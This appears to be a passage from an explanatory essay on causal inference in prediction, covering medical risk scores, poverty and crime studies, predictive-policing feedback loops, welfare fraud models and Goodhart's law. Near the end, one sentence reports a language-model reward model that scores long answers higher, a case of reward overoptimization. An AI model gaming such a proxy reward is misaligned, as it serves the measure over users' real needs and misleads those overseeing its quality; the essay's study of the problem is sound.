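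Retraining the score on new data can make the error permanent. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the general problem a name and a theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ, and ℓ is the error on a case z, then the model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to create:

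PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from D(θ) leaves it unchanged.

The radiotherapy score becomes stable after one round of retraining. It now predicts 70 percent survival for slow tumours and 20 percent for fast ones, the clinic keeps treating only slow tumours, and both predictions are correct. Its average squared error is 0.185, compared with 0.225 for the original score when everyone received treatment. The error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where 80 percent die than in one where 60 percent die. So a developer who accounts for performativity but aims only to reduce prediction error may still prefer the policy under which more people die.

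Other scores may never settle on a stable value. Suppose that 9 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die if admitted to hospital and 25 percent die if sent home, and that the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 percent. A score trained on the records of admitted patients puts their risk at 9 percent, so the hospital sends them home, and 25 percent of them die. After retraining, the score rises to 25 percent and the hospital admits them again. Their death rate falls to 9 percent, and after the next retraining the hospital sends them home again.

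Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. A strict admission threshold violates the second condition, because a tiny change in a score near 10 percent can change the treatment of an entire group.

### Treatments hidden in the training data

Most medical prediction models learn from records in which some patients received the treatment doctors are now deciding whether to give. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) examines three common ways of handling that treatment in the data and finds that each has a causal blind spot. Ideally, a doctor and patient would know the patient's risk with the treatment and the risk without it. Standard models often appear to provide these two numbers when they do not.

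Some developers include the treatment as an input. PREDICT, a model based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease using inputs that include whether the person takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, with particular blood pressure and cholesterol readings, the estimate is 15 percent. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers it to 11 percent.

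This is no reason for her to stop taking the pills. People usually take them because a doctor has diagnosed high blood pressure, and the model has no input for an earlier diagnosis. The 11 percent applies to people with her other characteristics who did not need the medication, so it is not an estimate of her risk if she stopped taking it.

Lifestyle factors can mislead in the same way. In several models of heart patients, obesity is associated with lower death rates. Obesity can cause heart disease, so heart patients without obesity are more likely to have some other cause, such as a genetic condition, which may be more dangerous. As with the company that hired people who could either code or interview well, the correlation can arise because of who is in the records, in this case only people who already have heart disease, so it gives them no reason to gain weight.

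A British study of more than 17 million adults found a lower risk of death from COVID-19 among smokers than among non-smokers. Its model adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it may have hidden some of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against a causal interpretation, but van Geloven and colleagues report that policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and that France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

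Other developers use only the records of patients who received the treatment. A review of models that predict death among patients on ECMO found 58 studies, all of which used only such records. The stated main aim of eleven was to help decide whether to start ECMO. But doctors had already chosen the patients in the records for ECMO, probably because they seemed likely to benefit. The models may not apply to patients those doctors would have turned down, and they cannot predict what would happen without ECMO.

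Developers can also ignore treatment altogether, as in the pneumonia project, which produces an ordinary risk score that reflects the care patients received at the time. QRISK3, which doctors in the United Kingdom use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has this limitation. It predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years, and some people in its data started taking statins during that period. A person may therefore have a low score partly because similar people later took the drug.

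The size of the distortion depends on how many people received the treatment and how well it worked. Suppose a group's risk without statins is 12 percent, a third of the group start taking them early on, and the drug reduces risk by a quarter. The recorded risk will be 11 percent, which is slightly misleading. If a group almost always receives a highly effective treatment, as patients with asthma apparently did, the recorded risk may be almost useless for estimating the risk without treatment.

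van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the risk under each treatment option, which requires either randomised trials or causal assumptions. They also point out that one of these risks is sometimes enough. A patient whose risk without treatment is very low does not need the treatment, however well it works.

### High risk and high benefit

Even a perfect estimate of the risk without treatment does not always identify the people whom treatment would help most. The benefit for people with characteristics x is

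benefit(x) = P(good outcome | do(treat), x) − P(good outcome | do(not treat), x)

A score for untreated risk estimates only the second probability. Ranking people by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit if the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group, it lowers a risk of 20 percent by 5 percentage points and a risk of 4 percent by 1 point. A doctor with a limited supply should then give it to the people at highest risk. This is a reasonable argument for using risk scores in preventive medicine, as long as the proportional reduction is roughly the same for everyone.

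The people at highest risk may not benefit most from a treatment if it has little effect on some of them. Suppose a reminder to fill in a form adds 0.3 to everyone's log-odds of doing it. A 5 percent chance of filling in the form rises to 6.6 percent, and a 95 percent chance rises to 96.2 percent, but a 50 percent chance rises to 57.4 percent. The reminder helps the people least likely to act alone less than it helps those with a middling chance.

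Athey, Keleher and Spiess found something similar in a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students (*Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, 2023). They randomly chose which students would get reminders to renew their financial aid applications. In one year of the experiment, about 37 percent of students filed early without reminders, and reminders raised this by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

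They then compared ways of choosing whom to remind. One common approach, favouring students who a model predicted were unlikely to renew without help, was detrimental. The most effective approach favoured students with intermediate chances of renewing. The researchers estimated that reminding half of the students under their preferred policy would achieve about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with an expected 50 percent for a randomly chosen half.

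The researchers assigned the reminders at random, so the results are good evidence about reminders, but they may not apply to other kinds of help. A student who ignores a text message might respond well to an hour with an adviser, so the best group to target could differ from one service to another. Reminders are also so cheap that a college may as well send them to everyone, and choosing whom to help matters more when the help is expensive.

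Businesses trying to keep customers also commonly target by risk, sending special offers to the customers they predict are most likely to leave. Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) analysed two field experiments in which companies had randomised their retention efforts, and found that the customers at highest risk of leaving were not necessarily the best ones to target. Choosing customers by how strongly they were likely to respond to the offer reduced departures significantly more than choosing them by risk.

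One possible reason is that many high-risk customers have already decided to leave. If an offer lowers the chance of leaving from 80 to 78 percent in one group and from 30 to 20 percent in another, it prevents five times as many departures per offer in the second group. A company that targets the customers most likely to leave would still send the offers to the first group, even if its model predicted that risk perfectly.

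Together, the two experiments show that high risk does not reliably predict high benefit. Neither involved medicine, where some treatments do help the sickest patients most.

### Choosing well with biased estimates

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2022) that a decision-maker often needs only to know whom to treat, and that a biased estimate of the treatment's effect can be good enough for that.

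A large biased dataset can sometimes support better decisions than a small unbiased one. Suppose a treatment raises survival by 12 percentage points in one group, 6 in another and 1 in a third, and a hospital wants to use it wherever the gain is at least 5 points. Confounded data might lead the hospital to estimate gains of 20, 11 and 3 points. These estimates are all far too high, but the hospital still makes the right choice for every group. A small unbiased trial might, by chance, put the middle group's gain at 4 points, and the hospital would wrongly deny that group the treatment.

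The same argument can justify using a non-causal score to target an action. If customers at higher risk of leaving also tend to respond more to an offer, a company can use their risk to decide who gets it, without estimating the offer's effect. This is cheaper because the company already has records of who left, while estimating the effect properly would usually mean withholding the offer from some customers at random.

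The argument works only if the bias leaves the important comparisons intact, which is itself a causal assumption. The assumption fails for the radiotherapy score, which ranks patients who gain nothing above those who gain 20 percentage points. It is especially likely to fail in medical records, because doctors try to give the most effective care to the patients who need it most. The better doctors succeed, the safer those patients look in the records, and the lower they rank on a score that ignores the care they received.

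Companies can often check the assumption cheaply by randomly choosing which customers near the top and bottom of the ranking get an offer, then comparing the results. Hospitals have less freedom to do this, because they could not ethically have sent home a random half of their pneumonia patients with asthma to find out whether the low scores were right.

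## Poverty and crime: what a predictor learns and what it does

Poverty and crime are clearly correlated. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) reports that American men in the bottom tenth by income are 60 times more likely to receive a prison sentence over five years than men in the top tenth. In Sweden, which has less inequality and a larger welfare state, the ratio is 20. Any model that predicts crime from such records will learn this pattern, either from income itself or from something that goes with it, such as a postcode. The pattern doesn't show whether more income would reduce crime. Researchers still disagree about that, and they can't ethically test it by making people poor at random.

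### What the records contain

A model that predicts crime usually learns from records of arrests, charges, convictions or reports to the police, sorted by person or area. It has no information about unrecorded offences. A correlation between low income and recorded crime has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Example | What extra income would do |
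|---|---|---|
| Income affects crime | People who are short of money steal | Reduce offences |
| Shared causes | A violent home leads to both low earnings and crime | Little, unless the money also changes the home |
| Crime lowers income | A conviction costs someone a job | Little |
| Heavier policing | Officers patrol poor areas more and record more of the offences there | Little, because the offences were never more common |

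Suppose two areas each have 100 drug offences a year, and police record 30 of them in the poor area and 10 in the rich one. A model trained on the records will predict three times as much crime in the poor area. If the patrols stay the same, this prediction will match next year's records, even though both areas have the same number of offences.

### Losing a disability benefit

Changes in the law sometimes take income away from one group and leave it with an otherwise similar group. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American cash benefit for people with disabilities and low incomes. A reform that took effect on 22 August 1996 required a medical review of children on SSI when they turned 18. Most of those who had turned 18 earlier moved onto the adult benefit without a review. Two people born a few weeks apart could therefore face very different chances of losing the benefit, for reasons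 unrelated to their families or neighbourhoods.

Deshpande and Mueller-Smith (2022), in *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, compared young people on either side of that date and followed them for two decades. In such designs, analysts divide the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the share of people affected. If, say, a reform removed an extra 30 percent of people from a benefit and raised the average number of charges by 0.06, the estimated effect would be 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.2 charges per person removed. This assumes that the reform affected charges only by removing people from the benefit.

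Losing SSI raised the number of criminal charges by 20 percent. Most of the increase was in charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution, and these charges rose by 60 percent. A London School of Economics article on the study (LSE 2022) reports very little increase in violent crime.

NBER's *The Impacts of Disability Benefits on Employment and Crime* (2022) reports that the people who lost SSI received nearly $10,000 a year less than those who kept it. Their average number of charges for income-generating offences rose from 0.63 to 1.0, and their chance of being incarcerated in a given year rose from 4.7 to 7.6 percent. The share earning at least $15,000 a year rose from 11 to 16 percent, but the share ever charged with an income-generating offence rose more, from 24 to 33 percent. Very few people both earned that much and were charged with such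 an offence.

Each removal gained taxpayers an average of $49,000 from lower benefit and health costs and higher tax revenue, but it also cost them $41,000 in policing, courts and incarceration. The researchers estimated the cost to victims at another $87,000, more than ten times the taxpayers' net gain of $8,000.

This is strong evidence about the effect of taking a disability benefit away from 18-year-olds in low-income families, but weaker evidence about income in general, because losing the benefit changed more than their income. Part of the government's saving came from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, so some of these young people probably also lost medical cover.

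### Winning a lottery

A lottery prize comes closer to changing income alone. The first version of *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) used four samples of Swedish lottery players and compared people whose prizes differed only by chance, such as those who had held the same number of tickets in the same draw. The researchers published their analysis plan before linking the prizes to criminal records, so they had less freedom to choose a method because it gave a striking result.

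Winning 1 million kronor, about $150,000, raised the chance of a conviction in the next seven years by an estimated 0.28 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95 percent confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 0.16 points. Prizes had no significant effect on any type of crime, including crime for economic gain.

The 2025 version adds more than a million American winners. The American data don't show how many tickets people bought, and winners of large prizes may differ from winners of small ones. The researchers therefore took the difference in imprisonment between winners of large and small prizes, and subtracted the same difference among people who would not win until eight years later. They estimated that a $100,000 prize raised the chance of a prison sentence by 0.043 percentage points, which is again indistinguishable from zero. About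 1.2 percent of the sample went to prison. A reduction of more than 0.071 points is unlikely.

Cesarini and colleagues converted each prize into a yearly income over 20 years to compare these results with the correlation. Among Swedes in general, a 10 percent higher income goes with a conviction risk 0.30 to 0.39 points lower. Raising income by 10 percent through a lottery prize lowers the risk by at most 0.08 points, based on the same kind of confidence interval. If lottery money works like other income, most of the correlation in Sweden must come from something other than income's effect on crime.

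The American lottery players had lower incomes and more prison sentences than the general population, and the researchers found no reduction in crime among the poorest players in either country. This is evidence against the objection that lottery players aren't poor enough for money to matter. In Sweden, winners in the poorest tenth were convicted more often after larger prizes, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

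### Comparing brothers and sisters

Siblings can grow up on different family incomes, because income changes over time and they are different ages when it does. Comparing siblings removes the influence of anything they share, measured or not. Swedish population registers make this possible on a large scale. Among 526,167 children born between 1989 and 1993, those from the poorest fifth of families were nearly seven times as likely to be convicted of a violent crime in adolescence as those from the richest fifth. This gap shrinks as the people compared become more similar.

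| Comparison | Risk in the poorest fifth relative to the richest |
|---|---|
| All children, adjusted for sex, birth year and birth order | 6.8 |
| Also adjusted for parents' education, age and psychiatric history | 3.9 |
| Cousins | 1.9 |
| Siblings | 0.95 |

The last figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 2.03, so the Swedish sibling comparison alone can't rule out a doubling of risk. Sariaslan, Mikkonen and colleagues (2021), in *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, obtained more precise results from 650,680 people in Finland. Each additional $15,000 in family income at age 15 was associated with a 23 percent lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. Between siblings, the difference in risk was at most 1 percent.

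Sariaslan and colleagues conclude that the association is not consistent with a causal interpretation. This is reasonable for temporary changes in family income, but it goes too far for lasting poverty, because siblings in a family that stays poor all grow up poor. In the Swedish data, family income averaged over each child's whole childhood had a correlation of 0.96 between siblings, so there was little difference left to study. If long-term poverty also makes parents ill or keeps the family in a dangerous neighbourhood, that may harm every child in the family, and comparing siblings will remove this effect of poverty along with the confounders.

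### How all three can be right

The three kinds of study changed different things for different people.

| Evidence | What changed | For whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI removal | Loss of nearly $10,000 a year | Disabled 18-year-olds from low-income families | More crime for money, little change in violence |
| Lotteries | A windfall | Adults in Sweden and the United States | No detectable reduction |
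| Siblings | Ups and downs in parents' income | Children in Sweden and Finland | No detectable effect on violent crime |

The results agree fairly well for violence, but less well for crime committed for money. Swedish lottery wins had no significant effect on crime for money, and the sibling comparison found similar patterns for property crime and violence.

One possible reason is that losing a basic income at 18 creates an urgent need for money, while most lottery winners already have enough to live on. Cesarini and colleagues favour another explanation. Some income support, including SSI, depends on staying out of trouble with the law, so a person who loses it also loses a reason to obey the law. They think incentives like this may explain why studies of benefits find effects and studies of lotteries don't. Their null results among the poorest winners support this explanation, but few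 of those winners can have been in the position of an 18-year-old with a disability and no other income. Both explanations could also be true.

Money can affect different offences in opposite directions. In research that Cesarini and colleagues review, crime for financial gain tends to rise towards the end of the payment cycle for government benefits, when recipients are running out of cash. Drug crime and domestic violence are higher when payments arrive. A study that counted all offences together could miss both effects.

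Evidence on children outside the Nordic countries is thinner. Randall Akee and colleagues studied American families who received a share of a casino's profits. According to Cesarini and colleagues, the study found that an extra $4,000 a year for four years made children 17.9 percentage points less likely to commit a minor crime by age 21. The standard error was 8.9 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be between less than 1 point and about 35. The casino may also have brought parents better jobs, which could explain part of the reduction.

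The evidence suggests that taking essential income away from some disadvantaged young people increases crime for money, and that differences in income explain only a small part of the correlation between poverty and crime in the wider population. The effect of growing up in lasting poverty is still unknown.

### One correlation, two policies

Suppose a city's model correctly predicts that a poor district will have three times as much recorded crime next year as a rich one. A councillor who thinks poverty causes crime will want to raise incomes in the poor district, and a police chief will want to send more patrols there. Both can cite the prediction, but it doesn't show that either plan would reduce crime.

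Whether the councillor's plan works depends on how recipients respond to the money. If a government concluded from the lottery results that money never affects crime, and cut disability benefits, theft could rise, as it did after the SSI reform. A government that instead concluded from the SSI results that money always matters, and gave every adult a lump sum, would probably prevent less crime than it expected. Income support may still be worthwhile because it makes people less poor, whether or not it reduces crime.

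Whether the police chief's plan makes sense depends on what the patrols are for. If officers only need to be nearby when someone calls for help, a forecast of where the calls will come from is enough, as with the umbrella. If the patrols are supposed to prevent crime, the city needs to know how much crime they prevent in each district and how many stops and arrests they lead to. The district with the most crime is not necessarily the one where an extra patrol would prevent the most.

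The patrols also affect the next set of records. If the poor district's figure is high partly because of heavy policing, more patrols will raise it further, and next year's model will recommend still more patrols. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it is next trained on.

### Patrols that follow their own records

The best-known software for directing patrols was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. It divided a city into squares 500 feet wide and estimated the rate of crime in each one:

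λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded crimes. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ and fades at the rate ω. The formula doesn't use race or income, but it also doesn't account for how often police were in the square to record crimes.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to find drug crime. They gave the algorithm the department's past records, and estimated actual drug use from public health data. The simulated police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, and the predictions moved further from the estimated rates of drug use. According to the news organisation The Markup, the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that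 people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this behaviour with a simple model. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day, a police department with one officer draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

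Suppose the areas have the same crime rate, but A has 60 percent of the balls at the start because police used to patrol it more. The long-run share of red balls is then random, with an average of 60 percent. The department can collect data forever without learning that the crime rates are the same.

Now suppose an officer sees a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If p is the current share of black balls, the expected share among newly added balls is

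0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

This is larger than p whenever both colours are present. It is 52.4 percent when p is 50 percent, and 90.8 percent when p is 90 percent. The black share therefore tends to grow, and it is certain to approach 100 percent in the long run. Almost every patrol then goes to B, and crime in A practically disappears from the records.

The proportions in this example change very slowly. If we ignore chance, the number of black balls grows by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14, each time the number of red balls doubles. An urn that started with 100 balls of each colour would contain about 3.5 trillion balls by the time 90 percent were black. The example therefore proves the direction of the feedback loop, but no police department would get close to the loop's end state this way.

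The loop runs faster if the crime rates are further apart or if the software discards old records, as PredPol did. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn simulation on the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug arrests, 609 and 379. These areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day, so patrols in proportion to crime would spend 56.7 percent of their time in the first area. When old balls were gradually removed from the urn, the share of patrols sent to the first area moved towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

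Dividing patrols in proportion to crime is a policy choice. A department that only wanted to observe as many crimes as possible should send its one officer to B every day, since 11 percent is more than 10. The feedback loop also makes the records useless for any other purpose, including finding out whether crime in A has risen.

### Correcting the urn

Ensign and colleagues propose a small change. After the officer sees a crime, the department draws a second ball from the urn, and adds a new ball to the records only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. Crimes from the more heavily patrolled area are thus more likely to be left out. If 90 percent of visits are to B, the expected numbers of new balls per day are:

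| | Black balls (B) | Red balls (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Original urn | 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| Corrected urn | 0.099 × 0.1 = 0.0099 | 0.010 × 0.9 = 0.009 |

The corrected numbers are in the ratio 11 to 10, the same as the crime rates, whatever the current mix of balls. B's share therefore settles at 52.4 percent. A department can filter the records in the same way before giving them to PredPol, without changing the software. In simulations with the Oakland data, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio when the records were filtered, whereas without the filter they varied wildly from one run to the next.

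The correction discards most of the records from the busiest areas, although a department could keep them all and give them less weight. It also accounts only for how often officers visit an area, so if they arrest people in A for things they would ignore in B, the filtered records will still exaggerate crime in A.

### When victims report the crimes

In the urn model, police learn about crime only by being there. But burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, and their reports weaken the feedback loop.

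Suppose victims report 100 crimes a year in A and 110 in B, regardless of where officers patrol. Patrols would discover another 20 if they spent all their time in A, or another 22 if they spent it all in B. If the department divides each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's records, B's share settles at 52.6 percent, very close to the correct 52.4 percent and far from 100 percent.

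The Oakland simulation is close to the worst case, because drug offences seldom have a victim who reports them. Many departments used PredPol for burglary and car theft instead. But victims' reports can also be biased if people in some neighbourhoods trust the police less and call them less often.

### Evidence from real police forces

PredPol's founders tested the software in a Los Angeles field trial, which Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues published in 2018. The trial measured actual arrests, so it avoids the assumptions of the simulations. The Markup reports that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether PredPol or human analysts chose where to patrol. This is evidence that the software did not make disparities worse than the analysts did. It can't show whether either directed patrols fairly, because both relied on the same department's records.

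Another 2018 study led by one of the founders estimated that if Indianapolis had used PredPol, Latino residents would have experienced two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt the change, which its chief executive said would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

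In 2021 The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In 27 of these places, low-income households were overrepresented in the areas with the most predictions. Most white residents lived in areas with no predictions or fewer than the median in 20 places, compared with seven for Latino residents and four for Black residents.

These figures show who would receive the extra patrols, but not whether the predictions were wrong. Poor areas would get more predictions if they had more crime, if police recorded more of it, or both. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, the investigation found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests, though hardly any departments would say whether officers had followed the predictions.

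A natural experiment gives better evidence about the effect of the patrols. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime predictions, which changed the squares officers saw on their maps. The software kept calculating the old predictions in the background, so Jabri could compare squares the old method chose before the change, when officers received them, with squares it chose afterwards, when they didn't.

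Sending officers to predicted squares reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 squares, with no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares. The patrols also reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, with no comparable fall for Black people. There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents increased.

The results suggest that the direction of the loop depends on the offence. If patrols deter robbery, the patrolled squares will have fewer recorded robberies, so the software will lower its predictions there and send officers elsewhere. Those squares may have been safe only because officers were there, much as the asthma patients looked low-risk because they received intensive care. Recorded traffic offences, however, rise with patrols because more officers record more of them. A department that fed traffic offences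 into its predictions would get a loop more like the one in the urn.

Comparing places with and without the patrols provides some evidence for the police chief's plan, which the accuracy of the predictions would not have provided. But this is one study of one jurisdiction, and it doesn't show whether patrols prevent more crime than other uses of the same money.

### Welfare fraud and the law

Governments have also scored individual welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to estimate which recipients were most likely to be breaking the benefit rules, and investigated those with high scores. The model learned from the files of people the city had already investigated. As with patrols, the city could find violations only where it looked, so past choices about whom to suspect influenced the new scores.

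The model's inputs included how well a person spoke Dutch. Someone who struggles with the language may well make more mistakes on a form, which would make the input useful for prediction without showing any intention to cheat. A high score could be a reason to investigate that person or to help them with the paperwork, and it doesn't show which would prevent more errors.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint account of the project in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reduced this bias on old records by changing the weights of the training examples, but in a 2023 trial on new applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also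 did no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" makes it debatable whether the ban covers systems that combine a profile with other evidence. The Act classifies systems that help public authorities grant or withdraw welfare benefits as high-risk, which brings additional duties, but does not ban them as such. The ban concerns predictions about people, so it generally does not cover software that ranks streets, as PredPol did.

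## Activity as productivity, cost as need: optimising a proxy

Police forces use arrests as a proxy for crime because nobody has a full list of offences. Employers have a similar difficulty with productivity, because they can easily count an accountant's emails, keystrokes and edited files but can't easily tell what an hour of her time was worth. The count may closely match her productivity in past data, but it can stop doing so once her pay or reputation depends on it.

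### What a reward does to a correlation

Suppose that an hour of useful work produces one unit of output and 100 events in a company's activity log. An hour of busywork, such as reformatting slides that were fine already, produces no output and 300 events. At first nobody does any busywork, and workers differ only in how many useful hours they put in. A model trained on the log will learn that

output = events / 100

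and its predictions will be perfect. The company then starts to score its staff by activity, and one worker moves three of her eight hours to busywork.

| | Useful hours | Busywork hours | Events | Actual output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | 8 | 0 | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| After scoring | 5 | 3 | 1,400 | 5 | 14 |

Her activity rises by 75 percent while her output falls from 8 units to 5. The causal graph is

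output ← useful hours → events ← busywork

with no arrow from events to output. The original correlation came entirely from useful hours, a common cause of the other two. The score gave her a reason to raise the number of events in the other way.

Retraining the model would not solve the problem. Suppose everyone still works eight hours, but some people have moved more of them to busywork than others. The new records fit the formula

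output = 12 − events / 200

so a perfect positive correlation has become a perfect negative one. If the company responded by rewarding low activity, its model would credit a person who did nothing all day with 12 units of output.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when somebody uses them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table gives examples of them using the activity score.

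| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects errors that happen to be high | The log overcounts some people at random, and many of them are among the top scorers |
| Extremal | The relationship is different at extreme values | Someone with 5,000 events a day is running a script |
| Causal | An intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal | A manager demands hourly status messages, which add events but no output |
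| Adversarial | People with goals of their own respond to the measure | Workers switch to busywork |

The regressional variant doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests, because height is only part of what makes a good player. A more accurate measure of ability would reduce the problem. In the causal variant, greater accuracy may not help at all, since a flawless log would still count all the pointless status messages.

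A learned reward model, which scores a language model's answers, can have the same fault. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes one that gives long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long.

The busywork example is both adversarial and causal. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The person responding to the incentive finds and uses a cause of the measure that whoever set the incentive had ignored.

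A correlation can also disappear harmlessly. If a manager gets everyone to do eight hours of useful work, everyone will log about 800 events, and the small differences between them will be noise. Activity will no longer predict who produces most, but total output will have risen.

### Paying for one task among several

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard economic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one of them. She will do some of both for a fixed salary. The employer has to decide how large a bonus α to pay for each unit of measured effort. The best choice is

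α = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × c)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. The denominator accounts for a separate problem, that a noisy measure makes pay unpredictable. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r), the noise in the measure (σ²), and how quickly the measured task becomes more burdensome as she does more of it (c).

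Suppose the measure has no noise, an extra hour of writing code is worth 3, and an extra hour of helping colleagues is worth 4. If each extra hour of coding displaces half an hour of help, the best bonus is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, a third of what it would be if coding were the only task. If each extra hour displaces 0.8 hours of help, the formula gives −0.2, and the employer should pay a fixed salary with no bonus for code.

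When a worker finds two tasks equally tiring, even a slight difference in reward gives her a reason to spend all her time on the one with the higher reward. In the activity example, an hour of busywork logs three times as many events as an hour of useful work. Someone who cared only about the score would do eight hours of busywork, log 2,400 events and produce nothing. The worker in the example moves only three hours to busywork, presumably because she also cares about doing her job, or about keeping it.

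The model gives a respectable reason for paying people a plain salary when much of their work is hard to measure. Teaching is the usual example, because tests miss much of what pupils learn. But an employer needs to know k to use the formula, and records from before the bonus don't contain it, because k is the effect of an intervention.

### Gaming and improvement

Some people respond to a score by getting better at what it is supposed to measure. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. The company gets better applicants if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, it gets the same applicants with longer lists of contributions.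 The correlation in the company's records is consistent with either explanation.

Their definition compares the quality Y that the company cares about before and after people respond to a score f:

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

The score incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. For the worker who took up busywork, the difference is 5 − 8 = −3.

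It is tempting to conclude that a score should use only features that cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that this rule is too simple. In their example, a feature X causes Y, and Y causes another feature Z. In the hiring case X might be practice, Y skill and Z open-source contributions. The score counts only Z, which has no effect on skill, but people can choose to change X as well. Suppose that changing X by x and Z by z costs an applicant

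½x² + ⅝z² − ½xz

The last term means that practice makes contributing easier. If the score gives one point for each unit of Z, the applicant's best response is to raise Z by 1 and X by 0.5, so her skill rises by 0.5. Without the last term, she would not change X, and the same score would produce only gaming. Whether a score leads to improvement therefore depends on what people can easily change as well as on the causal relationships.

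Miller and colleagues prove that designing a score that incentivises improvement is, in general, as hard as working out the causal structure, so an employer can't avoid the causal question by treating the problem as one of incentives. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later methods that answer this question by experimenting with the score or by using changes in published scores as natural experiments, but these methods work only for regression.

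Another option is to keep the formula secret, which *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes as a common response to gaming in areas such as credit scoring. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but people who don't know what raises their score also have less idea how to improve.

People who call a response "gaming" are usually taking the side of whoever runs the score. But a worker might create unnecessary events because the software ignored useful work she had already done.

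### Activity scores at work

That complaint has some basis. *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation published in August 2022, found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity, many of them in real time. The practice was also spreading to office jobs that require graduate degrees.

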